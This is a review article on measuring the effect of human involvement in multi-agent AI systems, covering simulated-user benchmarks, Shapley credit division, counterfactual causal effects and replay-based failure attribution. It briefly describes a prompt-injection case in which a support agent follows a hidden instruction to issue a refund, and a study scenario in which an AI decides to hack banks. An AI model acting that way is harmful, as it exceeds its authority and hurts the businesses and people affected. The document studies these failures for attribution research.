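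Some of the changed outcomes may be due to chance, since each task was run only once per setting. Wu and colleagues set the models to always pick the most likely next word, which makes runs more repeatable but doesn't guarantee identical ones. For GPT-4.1, the difference between 73 rescued tasks and 22 broken ones is too large to be luck, but the two rescued and four broken in the airline domain could easily be chance. Running full automation twice would show how many tasks change outcome without any human, and researchers could subtract that number before attributing the remaining changes to the user.

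### More initiative and fewer channels

In the agent-assisted setting, tested with GPT-4.1, the simulated user also volunteered information. Compared with equal partnership, this turned 27 of the 145 coding and research tasks from failures into successes and 13 from successes into failures. Most of the net gain was in coding, where 19 tasks became successes and six became failures, raising the success rate from 52.2% to 63.5%.

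A language model then examined the 13 broken tasks. It attributed seven to input that came too early, including six of the seven broken research tasks, and the other six to redundant or distracting input. It attributed none to an agent failure unrelated to the user. At least some of the 13 probably failed by chance, so some of the model's explanations may be for random variation. The timing problem may also arise because the user volunteered its information at a fixed turn, while a person watching the work could have waited for a better moment.

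Wu and colleagues also tested each type of human contribution separately on GPT-4.1, using a different set of problems for each. In the table below, the row on protected actions gives the percentage of tasks in which the agents took no protected action without approval. The other rows give the percentage of failed tasks that the user rescued.

| Problem | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
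|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user holds missing facts | 48 | 44 | 33 | 44 |
| The instructions omit a requirement | 29 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Some actions need approval | 51 | 54 | 100 | 97 |
| Several people must agree | 18 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| The work needs repeated checking | 14 | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| The goal changes during the task | 22 | 33 | 11 | 44 |

For five of the six problems, the best single channel did better than all three together. Clarification works best when the agents are missing a requirement, probably because they can learn it before they commit to a solution. Feedback works best when several people must agree on a result, probably because they can react to a draft.

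However, the highest of three noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, for the same reason that the synergy calculation overstates the better of human and AI. Some of the gaps are also tiny. For protected actions, 100% and 97% differ by one task out of 35.

Partial credit gives a different ranking. All three channels together beat every single channel on four of the six problems, and a single channel won only when several people had to agree or the work needed repeated checking. When actions needed approval, control alone (the agent can only ask for permission) produced a perfect safety rate but the lowest partial credit of any setting, 38.6 points against 47.4 with all three channels. The results support choosing channels to fit the problem, but they don't show that one channel is generally better than three.

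### Different kinds of user

In another test, the researchers kept the user's facts, goals and permissions the same and changed only the personality. Each domain had three personas. For coding, they were a novice who gave sparse answers, a senior reviewer who gave detailed ones and an impatient developer who wanted speed.

The difference between the best and worst persona was 63 percentage points in bargaining, 33 in research and 22 in coding, but less than 7 in the three customer-service domains. For GPT-4.1 in bargaining, the choice of persona therefore mattered more than having a user at all, which had raised success by 26 points. Bargaining is a special case because the user takes part in the negotiation, so the persona changes the difficulty of the task itself. An agreement is easier to reach with a user who gives way easily than with a hard bargainer.

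The user's share of steps differed by at most four percentage points between personas, so the amount of participation doesn't explain these gaps. Some differences also don't appear in the success rate. In telecom, success varied by less than three points, but the agents asked almost two more questions per task with one persona than with another.

To predict the effect for its own staff, a company would have to know how common each kind of user is among them. Neither the average for one default user nor the range between three invented characters provides that information.

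### The simulated user and the judge

In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 was the default simulated user and also judged any result that software couldn't check. When GPT-4.1 ran the agents too, the same model wrote the questions, answered them and helped score the outcome. It may interpret its own phrasing unusually well or give higher scores to its own style of work.

Wu and colleagues varied which model played the user on 60 tasks, ten from each domain. GPT-4.1 agents completed nine tasks alone, 16 with GPT-4.1 as the user, and 24 with DeepSeek-V3 as the user. With GPT-4.1-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 as the user, they completed between 16 and 24. The effect of human involvement thus ranged from 11.7 to 25 percentage points for the same agents and tasks. Claude agents gained 3.4 points when Claude played the user and 13.4 when GPT-4.1 did.

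Every combination produced a gain, and for GPT-4.1 agents the default user produced the smallest gain. Wu and colleagues reasonably conclude that their choice of user didn't inflate GPT-4.1's results. But if replacing one simulated user with another can double the gain, replacing it with a person could change the gain at least as much. The test also kept GPT-4.1 as the judge, so it can't show whether the judge was biased.

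Four human reviewers checked a sample of 79 of the benchmark's tasks, three per task, and passed 91% of them as realistic, workable and useful. This supports the quality of the tasks, but it doesn't test whether the simulated user behaves like a person. The researchers planned for people to check 600 of the judge's decisions, but they published no agreement figures.

The validity of the safety results depends less on the judge, because software rather than a language model checked whether the agents' protected actions had recorded approvals.

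### Comparing simulated users with real people

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tests agents with both simulated users and real people. The user and the agent share a workspace where they plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper, or analyse a table of data. Either can send messages or edit the shared document at any time.

In the simulated tests, GPT-4o played a user who had hidden preferences and knowledge about the task. The researchers compared an agent working alone with two kinds of collaborative agent, each on four language models. The more successful kind first decides whether to act, send a message or wait, and then works out the details. All of these models are from 2024, so the absolute scores are out of date.

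Shao and colleagues report how often the team delivered anything within 30 steps separately from how good the delivered work was. Teams with the better collaborative agent delivered better work than the agent alone in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. But the teams often had a lower delivery rate, because ignored messages, repeated requests and repeated or missing actions used up their steps.

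The average quality of delivered work excludes these failures. Multiplying it by the delivery rate gives an overall score that counts each undelivered task as zero. Adding the simulated user usually improved the quality of the delivered work, but it improved the overall score in only five of the 12 combinations, though some of the losses were very small.

In the test with real people, 99 participants worked with the GPT-4o version of the better agent in 150 sessions, 50 for each task. The table compares their results with those of the same agent working with a simulated user. Scores range from 0 to 1, and undelivered work scores zero.

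| Task | Delivered: agent alone | Delivered: simulated user | Delivered: real person | Score: agent alone | Score: simulated user | Real users who preferred the joint result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 87% | 74% | 100% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 86% |
| Reviewing earlier work | 96% | 97% | 100% | 0.56 | 0.64 | 66% |
| Data analysis | 99% | 89% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 74% |

Every session with a real person produced a result, which Shao and colleagues attribute to participants actively making sure the work got finished. The simulated user apparently did this less well, which turned a possible gain into a small loss in two of the three tasks.

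The simulated tests also rank the tasks differently from the real sessions. They show the largest loss in travel planning, where real people most often preferred the joint result. Their only gain is in reviewing earlier work, where that preference was weakest. The two measures aren't equivalent, because an automatic grader scored the simulated work, while people compared the joint result with what an agent had produced from their initial request, and may have favoured work they had helped to shape. The real sessions also used live tools such as Google Maps. Still, a designer who used the simulated scores to decide where to involve people might have left them out of travel planning.

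The simulated users did better at reproducing the kinds of mistake that agents make with people. Three of the researchers classified errors in 150 real and 150 simulated sessions using a list of 26 types. When the types were ranked by frequency, the correlation between the real and simulated rankings was 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Communication errors were the most common in both, affecting 65% of real sessions and 80% of simulated ones. Errors in handling the limits of tools and other resources appeared in 28% of real sessions but 13% of simulated ones, perhaps because the simulated tools drew on fixed databases.

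That correlation makes simulated users useful for finding faults to fix. It is little evidence of the effect of human involvement, which depends on how much each error harms performance and on whether the user recovers from it. A simulator could match the order of all 26 types and still show that human involvement helps when it actually hurts, or the reverse.

Whether the person and the agent must take turns matters to real people too. In another test, 20 professionals in travel planning and 20 in data analysis compared the usual workspace with a version that required turns. In each group, 70% preferred being able to act at any time. The groups are small, so this preference is only suggestive, but the travel planners also reported significantly higher satisfaction without turns. HAS-Bench pauses the agent whenever it consults the user, so its results may not carry over to a workspace where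 both can keep working.

Limiting what a simulated user can invent can make it more reliable. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres and colleagues gave the simulated customer a simulated phone. The customer can act only through the phone's tools and works from what the phone displays, which makes it less likely to report that a setting is on when it is off. The benchmark also builds longer problems by combining small faults, so researchers can test how the drop in performance from having to guide a customer changes with the difficulty of the repair. These controls make the customer's reports more accurate, but they don't show how patient, distracted or confused a real customer would be.

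### When extra collaborators lower the score

Most of these tests add one user. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) used the *Collaborative Gym* workspace to test the effect of adding two. One AI agent answered 38 archaeology questions from tables of data, working alone, with one simulated collaborator or with two. One collaborator was told to focus on the data and calculations, and the other on the meaning of the question and the strength of the evidence. Running each question three times in each of 13 arrangements produced 1,482 sessions.

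The agent alone scored 0.71 out of 1. In the ordinary workspace it scored 0.69 with the data specialist, 0.68 with the researcher and 0.63 with both. The larger team exchanged more messages and its simulated humans did more work, but its answers were worse.

In one run in the ordinary workspace, the agent didn't act on useful advice from the data specialist. They had to find the century in which copper first peaked, which was the 35th century BCE. The data specialist asked for broader evidence and a check that the answer matched the question. The agent didn't have to do either before writing its conclusion, so it smoothed the data, picked a later peak and answered with the 9th century BCE.

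Kotalwar and colleagues then added two forms of structure, a shared memory and a set of approval steps. The team wrote the memory before starting, recording who knew what, who was responsible for which part and what evidence the answer needed. The approval steps stopped selected actions until a particular team member agreed to them. In the full version, the team used its memory to decide which actions needed approval and from whom. When the researchers tested approval steps without the memory, they assigned the approvers themselves.

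| Simulated collaborators | Ordinary workspace | Shared memory only | Approval steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data specialist | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Both collaborators | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

For the team with two collaborators, the full structure raised the score by 0.13, a gain that neither part achieved alone. A plausible reason is that the memory helps the team choose a suitable approver, and the approval step makes the agent wait for that person's check. In the full version of the copper task, the data specialist checked how the agent defined a peak before the agent compared the results, and the agent revised its calculation.

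The evidence that structure helped a team of three is stronger than the evidence that the team did better than the agent alone. The best team scored 0.05 more than the agent did by itself, but each of those averages has a standard error of 0.05, so the advantage could be due to chance. The drop from 0.71 to 0.63 in the unstructured team is also uncertain, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.06.

A separate measure of how well the evidence supported the answer gave a similar result, with scores of 0.28 for the agent alone, 0.19 for the unstructured team and 0.23 for the structured one. The structured team also sent 18 messages per session, compared with 6 for the unstructured team. With real staff, that extra communication would take paid time, which the performance score doesn't include.

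All participants ran on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, and the collaborators' instructions mostly told them what to pay attention to, so the collaborators may have known little that the agent didn't. This could explain why adding them lowered the score here, whereas in HAS-Bench, users who had facts the agent lacked and the authority to approve actions raised scores. An archaeologist who recognised a misleading column in the data might improve the answer even in a badly organised team.

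Kotalwar and colleagues cite the *Collaborative Gym* comparison to support using simulated collaborators. That comparison covered one user at a time, simulated by a different model, and found a similar order of errors but not similar gains. Kotalwar and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated collaborators may vary less than people do in strategy and initiative, and they recommend using simulations to choose which arrangements to test with people. Their results suggest an inexpensive first trial comparing real analysts in teams of three, with and without the shared memory and approval steps, to the same agent working alone.

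## Tracing the effect of one decision and dividing the credit

Tests with simulated users can show how often human involvement rescues or breaks a task. After a particular emergency, people want to know whether the commander's decision helped that time and which engines contributed. Average scores can't show this for a single decision, such as the order that moved an engine from a warehouse to a school in the sixth minute. Any gain might have come from that engine's own work or from other engines that changed their plans after it moved.

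Answering this means dividing the credit for a result among several causes. This is easiest to see with whole team members, because a researcher can calculate each member's contribution from the scores of different teams.

### Removal value and the Shapley value

Suppose that two agents, a and b, and a human, h, have worked in every possible combination, with these average scores:

| Team | a | b | h | a and b | a and h | b and h | All three |
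|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 30 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 55 |

A member's removal value is the team's result minus the result without that member. The human's removal value is 55 − 50 = 5. This equals the effect of human involvement, because the agents-alone baseline is the team without the human. Agent a's removal value is 25 and agent b's is 5. The three values add up to 35, which leaves 20 of the team's 55 points uncredited.

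The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does account for all of them. The members join one at a time, starting from an empty team worth zero, and each gets credit for whatever the score rises by when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders of joining:

| Order of joining | a adds | b adds | h adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, h | 30 | 20 | 5 |
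| a, h, b | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| b, a, h | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| b, h, a | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| h, a, b | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| h, b, a | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| **Average** | **28.33** | **18.33** | **8.33** |

The human's value is (5 + 20 + 5 + 0 + 10 + 10) / 6 = 8.33, and the three averages add up to 55. For a team of n members, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

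where S runs over every team that leaves out member i, |S| is its size and v is its score. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. *Compositional RL* (2026) lists four conditions that only this rule satisfies. The shares add up to the full team's result, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never changes a result gets nothing, and adding two games together adds the shares.

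These properties are good for dividing a bonus, but they don't help with the choice between this team with the human and the same team without. Suppose the human's time costs the equivalent of 7 points. The team is then worth 55 − 7 = 48 with the human and 50 without, so the agents should work alone. The removal value of 5 gives the right answer because it is less than 7. The Shapley value of 8.33 suggests keeping the human, because it averages in the 10 points the human scores alone and the 20 the human adds to agent a, even though nobody is proposing to use either of those teams.

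Including costs in the Shapley value doesn't solve this. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) subtracts each agent's running cost before calculating the value, so that an expensive agent doesn't get full credit for good work. In the example, the human's value would still be positive (8.33 − 7 = 1.33), even though the team would gain 2 points by removing the human.

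Removal values can mislead someone who uses them for two decisions at once. Removing b lowers the score by 5 points, and so does removing h, but removing both lowers it by 25, because a scores only 30 alone. If two reviewers would each catch the same fault, each has a removal value of zero, but dismissing both lets the fault through. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes a similar difference for duplicate solutions, among which the Shapley value divides the credit equally. An organisation thinking of dismissing both reviewers should calculate the removal value of the pair.

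A removal value needs two team scores, while exact Shapley values for a commander and ten engines need the scores of 2,047 teams. Researchers therefore usually sample some of the orders in which members could join the team, as *Crowd IQ* (2024) did for people whose combined answers to an intelligence test formed a team score.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) saves computation by approximating Shapley values with removal values when it trains a team of language-model agents. Each worker's credit is the team's result minus the result with that worker masked. The planner, which directs the workers, gets a share of their average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. This may be acceptable for training, but it would be a poor way to evaluate a human planner, because a human whose orders made every worker harmful would score zero instead of a negative number.

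How often a member acts is no substitute for either value. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents bid for tasks. When they had no memory of earlier auctions, the largest agent always had the highest Shapley value but didn't always win the most tasks.

### What would have happened in the same run

Removing the commander cancels every order the commander gave, so a removal value can't isolate the effect of moving the engine to the school. Measuring that effect requires a model of how the run would have continued if the engine had stayed.

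A structural causal model is one way to build a counterfactual. In the model, each event in the run, such as the spread of a fire or an agent's next action, is a function of earlier events and a noise term, which stands for every unrecorded influence on the event. Once the noise terms are fixed, the model produces exactly one run. To find a counterfactual, a researcher infers which noise values are compatible with what happened, changes one action, and calculates the run again with the same noise values.

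Keeping the noise makes the answer specific to this run. Suppose a building survives 60% of the time with one engine and 80% of the time with two. The commander sent one engine, and the building burned. The chance that a second engine would have saved it is probably less than 80%, because the loss is evidence that this fire was fiercer than most. Let the noise be a number between 0 and 100, where a higher number means a milder fire. With one engine the building burns if the number is below 40, and with two it burns if the number is below 20. The building burned with one engine, so the number was below 40. In half of those cases it was at least 20, so a second engine would have had a 50% chance of saving the building.

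The total counterfactual effect of an alternative action is the expected outcome with that action minus the actual outcome. If survival counts as 1 and loss as 0, the effect of sending a second engine is 0.5. A positive number means the alternative would have been better, so the sign is opposite to that of the effect of the commander's actual order.

### The part that passes through other agents

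A large total effect doesn't show why the alternative would have worked. Suppose an AI recommends treatment C for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the patient dies. If the AI had recommended treatment E, the patient would probably have lived. Perhaps E is the better treatment, or perhaps recommending it would have alarmed the clinician, who would then have overridden the AI and chosen something else that worked.

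Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, separate these explanations. An agent-specific effect is the part of an action's effect on the outcome that passes through the responses of chosen other agents. For the clinician, the calculation compares versions of the same case:

- In the actual run, the AI recommends C.
- In the alternative run, the AI recommends E, and both the AI and the clinician respond naturally from then on.
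- In the mixed run, the AI recommends C and takes all the later actions it actually took, but the clinician acts as in the alternative run.

The clinician-specific effect is the outcome of the mixed run minus the outcome of the actual run. If the patient survives in the mixed run, the clinician's changed behaviour was enough to save them without any change in the AI's recommendation.

To estimate the effect, an algorithm repeats four steps:

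1. Draw a set of noise values compatible with the recorded run.
2. Calculate the alternative run with those values and note what the clinician does.
3. Calculate the mixed run with the same values, using the clinician's actions from step 2 and the AI's recorded actions.
4. Note whether the patient survives.

Triantafyllou and colleagues used 100 repetitions. If the patient died in reality but survives in 30 of the 100 mixed runs, the clinician-specific effect is 0.30.

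An older measure, the path-specific effect, keeps some connections in the causal model and switches off others. It gives odd results when people and agents act in turn. One version blocks the first treatment's direct influence on the patient and holds the AI's later actions fixed when calculating the clinician's responses. A clinician who ignores the AI and looks only at the patient then never sees a changed patient, so the effect is always zero. If the researcher restores the direct influence, the effect can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything. The mixed run avoids both errors because the clinician responds to the full alternative run, while the outcome depends on the treatments the AI actually recommended.

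### The assumption that produces a single answer

The 50% in the fire example depended on an assumption about the noise. If whether a building would survive with one engine is independent of whether it would survive with two, the answer is 80%. If no fire that would destroy the building with two engines would also destroy it with one, the answer is 100%. All three models predict survival rates of 60% with one engine and 80% with two. Further trials can't show which model is right, because nobody can observe the same fire with both one engine and two.

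Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that agent-specific effects have this problem in general, and they solve it by assuming noise monotonicity. This means that each variable's possible values can be ranked so that more noise never leads to a lower-ranked value, whatever the circumstances. In the fire example, a building that survives a fire would also survive a milder one with the same number of engines, which gives 50%. They also assume that the noise terms are independent of each other. Under these two assumptions, the rankings and the frequencies of past events determine the agent-specific effect, and the algorithm's estimates are right on average.

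For any set of probabilities and any ranking, there is a model that satisfies the assumption of noise monotonicity and reproduces those probabilities exactly. This makes the method widely applicable, but no amount of data on frequencies can refute the assumption. Unlike survival and loss, eight possible treatments have no obvious order, so the researcher has to choose a ranking, and different rankings can give different answers.

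### An AI and a clinician treating sepsis

To test the measure, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a simulator of sepsis treatment in which an AI and a clinician share control. In each round, the AI receives the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, and oxygen and glucose levels, and recommends one of eight treatments. These are the possible combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation, including none of them. The clinician accepts the recommendation or replaces it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

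The clinician was a program too. The researchers calculated its treatment choices from the simulator's true probabilities, and the AI's choices from altered ones that made antibiotics look more effective and vasopressors less effective. This difference gave the clinician a reason to override the AI. A single trust parameter, the same for every patient and round, set how likely the clinician was to do so.

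For each trust level, the researchers generated 100 failed treatments and examined every alternative action either party could have taken. They kept the 9,197 alternatives with a total counterfactual effect of at least 0.8, meaning the change would probably have saved the patient.

Many of these effects came through the other party's response. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the selected changes to the AI's recommendations had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Someone looking only at the total effect would have concluded that the AI should have recommended a different treatment, even though most of the benefit came from the clinician's response. The 40% figure doesn't apply to all recommendations, because the researchers selected decisions where a change would have made a large difference in failed cases.

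The clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything. The path-specific effect was still positive at that point, even though a clinician who never intervenes can't pass on any effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the measure could show how much a clinician trusts an AI. But calculating it already requires a model of when the clinician overrides the AI, so counting overrides would be simpler.

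### Splitting the whole effect

The agent-specific effect covers only one part of the total. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the rest as well. They start with a mixed run in which the original action stands but all the agents, including the one whose action is in question, later behave as they would have after the alternative. Then

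total effect = (mixed − actual) + (alternative − mixed)

where each word stands for the expected outcome of that run. The first bracket is the part that passes through the agents' responses. The second is the part that passes through the state of the world, such as the condition of the patient.

In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation in step 10 and the patient died. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors instead of ventilation, with the same antibiotics, the patient would have had an 82% chance of surviving. The expected outcome of the mixed run is 0.374, so 0.374 of the 0.82 total effect passes through later responses and the remaining 0.446 through the patient's condition.

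Triantafyllou and colleagues then divide the agents' part using Shapley values. The score of a group of agents is the effect that passes through that group alone. The published percentages imply this division of the case:

| Route of the effect | Gain in survival probability | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's condition | 0.446 | 54.4% |
| The AI's later responses | 0.217 | 26.5% |
| The clinician's own later responses | 0.157 | 19.1% |
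| Total | 0.820 | 100% |

The Shapley value is suitable here because the aim is to divide a fixed total rather than to decide which agents to remove. In a larger test with 600 failed treatments and 8,728 alternative actions, the effects through the clinician alone and the AI alone did not add up to the effect through both, with a discrepancy of up to 95%. The Shapley values always added up. As before, the clinician's share fell to zero as trust rose.

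The researchers propose using the table to assign blame. If the clinician could not have predicted how an unfamiliar AI would respond, the clinician might carry the other 73.5% of the blame for the decision in step 10. The calculation doesn't show whether a person should have foreseen something, so that must be judged separately.

To divide the part of the effect that passes through the patient's condition, the researchers measure how much more precisely they could estimate it if they knew the noise at each moment. The moments where this knowledge would reduce uncertainty most get the largest shares. In the example, nearly all of this part went to the patient's state in step 13. Across the 437 actions they tested, a few moments usually received most of the share. These shares show where better information would make the counterfactual more certain, which may not be where treatment mattered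 most. If the simulator had no randomness, the method could not divide the effect because there would be no uncertainty to reduce.

The split between agents and state also depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose a patient survives only if the clinician changes the drug and the AI then changes its next recommendation. Changing the AI's response first doesn't save the patient, but then changing the drug does, so the formula assigns the whole effect to the patient's condition. The reverse order would assign the whole effect to the agents. The total is the same either way. The Shapley values average over such orders within the group of agents, but the main split uses only one order, so the 54.4% partly depends on that choice of order.

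### A planner that cannot touch the world

Triantafyllou and colleagues also tried the decomposition on a team that included a language model. A planner running on a Llama 2 model told two software actors which coloured objects to pick up in a grid and where to deliver them. Each colour had its own reward, and some cells had random penalties that were lower for an actor with a matching object.

In the recorded run, both actors picked up pink objects as instructed. When the researchers forced the second actor to disobey and take a green one, the planner noticed and redirected it to the green delivery point. In one sampled version of the run, the total reward rose from 183.2 to 199.0. The second actor got all the credit for the part of the effect that passed through the agents, and the planner got none. This is because the planner's instructions affect the environment only through the actors'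 movements, so changing an instruction has no effect once the calculation fixes those movements.

This is a problem for measuring a human commander in the same way. If the fire engines count as agents, a commander who reacts well and issues a better order gets no credit for that response, and the engine that obeys gets all of it. If the engines count as equipment that carries out orders, the credit goes to the commander. The sepsis simulator avoids this problem because the clinician's override changes the treatment directly. A study of human commanders would have to choose one of these models and justify it before calculating anything.

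The decomposition works better when the action being traced is the human's order. When the researchers changed the planner's instruction instead of the actor's choice, the total effect was the same, and the decomposition assigned all of it to the second actor's response. A similar result for the commander's order in the sixth minute would show that the order had its effect through the engines that responded.

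### When the causal model is wrong

Nobody knows the true counterfactuals in the sepsis simulator, so Triantafyllou and colleagues measured errors in a simpler world they had programmed themselves. Six agents move through a small network and try to finish with two agents at each of three end points. Each agent has its own probability of making a random move, from 5% to 30%. The researchers took 854 alternative actions from 500 failed runs and compared the estimate for each with the correct value.

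When estimates of the agents' probabilities of random moves were off by up to five percentage points, the results stayed fairly accurate, especially where the true effect was small. Using the wrong ranking of the moves caused large errors, but reversing the correct ranking did little harm, as expected, because a ranking and its reverse match up the same outcomes.

In the sepsis experiments, five randomly chosen sets of rankings produced similar trends in the average effects. The averages therefore seem stable, but a hospital investigating a single death needs the estimate for that patient. The similar trends don't show that this estimate is equally stable, because errors in individual cases can cancel out when averaged over thousands of patients.

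A cautious researcher can report a range. In the fire example, with no assumption about the noise beyond the two survival rates, the probability that a second engine would have saved the building is between 50% and 100%. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) derives formulas for such bounds when the probabilities are also uncertain. If the whole range of an effect is positive, the alternative would have helped under every model considered. However, the parts of a decomposition may no longer add up exactly when they are reported as ranges.

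Information that only the human had causes a different kind of error. A clinician may override the AI because the patient looks pale, and pallor may also predict death. If the record omits pallor, the noise terms for the clinician's action and the patient's condition are no longer independent. The model will then count some of the harm from the patient's worse condition as an effect of the override. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave hidden common causes to future work.

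Inaccurate models of human behaviour are especially harmful here because the calculation depends on what the person would have done in a situation that never arose. The simulated clinician's habits were fixed and known exactly, but a real clinician may trust the AI less after its third bad recommendation. If the alternative action removes that recommendation, the clinician's trust should be higher in the alternative run, and a model with constant trust will predict too many overrides. The test with errors of five percentage points covers slight misjudgements of how random an agent is, but not changes in behaviour as a person learns, tires or loses patience.

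### Tracing decisions in teams of language models

With language-model agents, researchers can avoid some of this modelling by rerunning the agents. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats an agent's run as a causal model and intervenes on one step at a time. The program can force a different action, replace what the agent observed, edit the history, switch to another model or let the same model decide again. It then runs the remaining steps many times and measures how often the bad outcome recurs.

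Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund does the harm, but the agent decided to do it one step earlier. Rerunning the order lookup also appears to help, because the agent then repeats every later step, including the decision. Shah therefore identifies the cause as the latest step at which deciding again still clearly changes the outcome.

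This rule finds the last chance to prevent the failure, which may not be the first mistake. When a person approves risky actions, the last chance will often be the approval. The rule could then attribute the failure to the human even if an agent proposed the harmful action and described it misleadingly.

When a failure requires two mistakes, Shah applies Shapley values to steps instead of team members. In one artificial test, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and the published total implies that each step went wrong 30% of the time. Redoing both steps would prevent 91% of the failures. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for an irrelevant third step, and they added up to 0.909. The tests with known answers used only artificial models like this one. Shah also excludes tools with real side effects, because repeated runs could, for example, issue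 the same refund a hundred times.

*CausalFlow* (2026) asks a language model for several corrected versions of a step and reruns the rest of the task. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success. This test is useful for finding a repair, but it is a harsh measure of responsibility because, with enough suggestions, a better order will turn up for almost any decision a commander made, including reasonable ones.

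Other methods extend the idea to teams. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes one called C3, which holds everything before a decision fixed, samples other messages that one agent could have sent, and compares how well the team performs after each. *MACIE* (2025) replaces all of an agent's actions with baseline ones and uses a learned causal model to predict how the other agents would respond. The result is closer to a removal value than to the effect of a single decision, and it depends on the learned model and the chosen baseline.

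Having a language model read the transcript and name the cause takes fewer resources, and Wu and colleagues did this for the 13 tasks that a more active user broke. But Shah reports that, at best, this approach identified the decisive step only about 14% of the time on the Who&When benchmark. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. Human intuition is also biased. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), either a human or an AI told the other to make money, and the other independently decided to hack banks. Participants assigned more causality and blame to whichever did the hacking.

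Researchers built these replay methods for software, which can decide again under the same conditions. A person's answer could fit into Shah's framework as something the agent observed. A researcher could then replace "approve" with "reject", run the agents again many times and compare the results, without any model of the person. This works for the last human decision in a run. If the researcher changes an earlier decision, the person would see different results and give different answers later, so the researcher needs to bring the person back or use a simulated user or a model of how the person behaves.

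## Estimating the effect from records of deployed agents

An organisation that already uses agents has records of thousands of real runs. A person stepped in during some of these runs, and the agents finished others without help. Comparing the success rates of the two groups gives a misleading estimate of the effect of human involvement, because people tend to step in when the agents are struggling.

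Take 1,000 invented runs, 800 easy and 200 hard, in which people helped with 80 of the easy ones and 180 of the hard ones:

| Runs | Aided | Successes | Rate | Unaided | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 76 | 95% | 720 | 648 | 90% |
| Hard | 180 | 72 | 40% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 260 | 148 | 57% | 740 | 652 | 88% |

Help raises success by 5 points on the easy runs and doubles it on the hard ones, yet the aided runs succeed 31 points less often overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because 69% of the aided runs were hard, compared with 3% of the unaided ones.

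Which effect to estimate depends on what the organisation wants to know. Without any help, the agents would have completed 90% of the easy runs and 20% of the hard ones, or 760 in all. They actually completed 800, so the help people gave raised the success rate by 4 percentage points. All 40 extra successes came from the 260 aided runs, where help raised the success rate by about 15 points. Helping with every run would have produced 840 successes, a rate 8 points higher than with no help.

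Users interrupt deployed agents for different reasons, and an interruption can come during a run that is going well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's language model, Claude, to sort 500,000 user interruptions of its coding agent, Claude Code, by reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally.

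Interruptions became more common as the tasks became more complex, as in the example. Anthropic found the opposite pattern among other companies' agents that run on Claude, where Claude labeled 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks as involving a person, and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, since Claude sometimes labeled an action this way when no person was involved. A raw comparison of those actions would make human involvement look better than it is.

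Run length adds another bias. Half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of work between a user's request and the agent's next stop, last less than about 45 seconds. Nobody has a chance to interrupt an agent that finishes correctly in that time, so quick successes end up in the unaided group.

### Correcting the comparison

The company can remove the bias by deciding at random, for each run, whether a person reviews the work. The reviewed and unreviewed runs then have about the same mix of easy and hard ones. In the example, the reviewed runs would succeed 84% of the time and the others 76%, and the 8-point difference matches the effect of helping with everything.

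The company could also randomly assign whether a person is available, and let that person decide whether to step in. Success would then be 80% with someone available and 76% without, and the difference is the 4-point effect of the present practice. An available person steps in on 26% of runs, so dividing 4 points by 0.26 gives the 15-point effect on those runs. The division assumes that an available person who doesn't step in has no effect on the run. That assumption would fail if agents stopped to ask more questions when they knew someone could answer.

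Detecting the 4-point difference reliably would take about 1,700 runs in each group, and the 8-point difference about 390. Reviewers must also follow the random assignment, and the review of one run must not affect another run. A reviewer who checks only half of the runs has more time for each, so the trial may overstate what the same person would achieve when reviewing everything. Some actions are too dangerous to let random assignment decide whether they are reviewed, and a trial that excludes them can't measure the effect of reviewing them.

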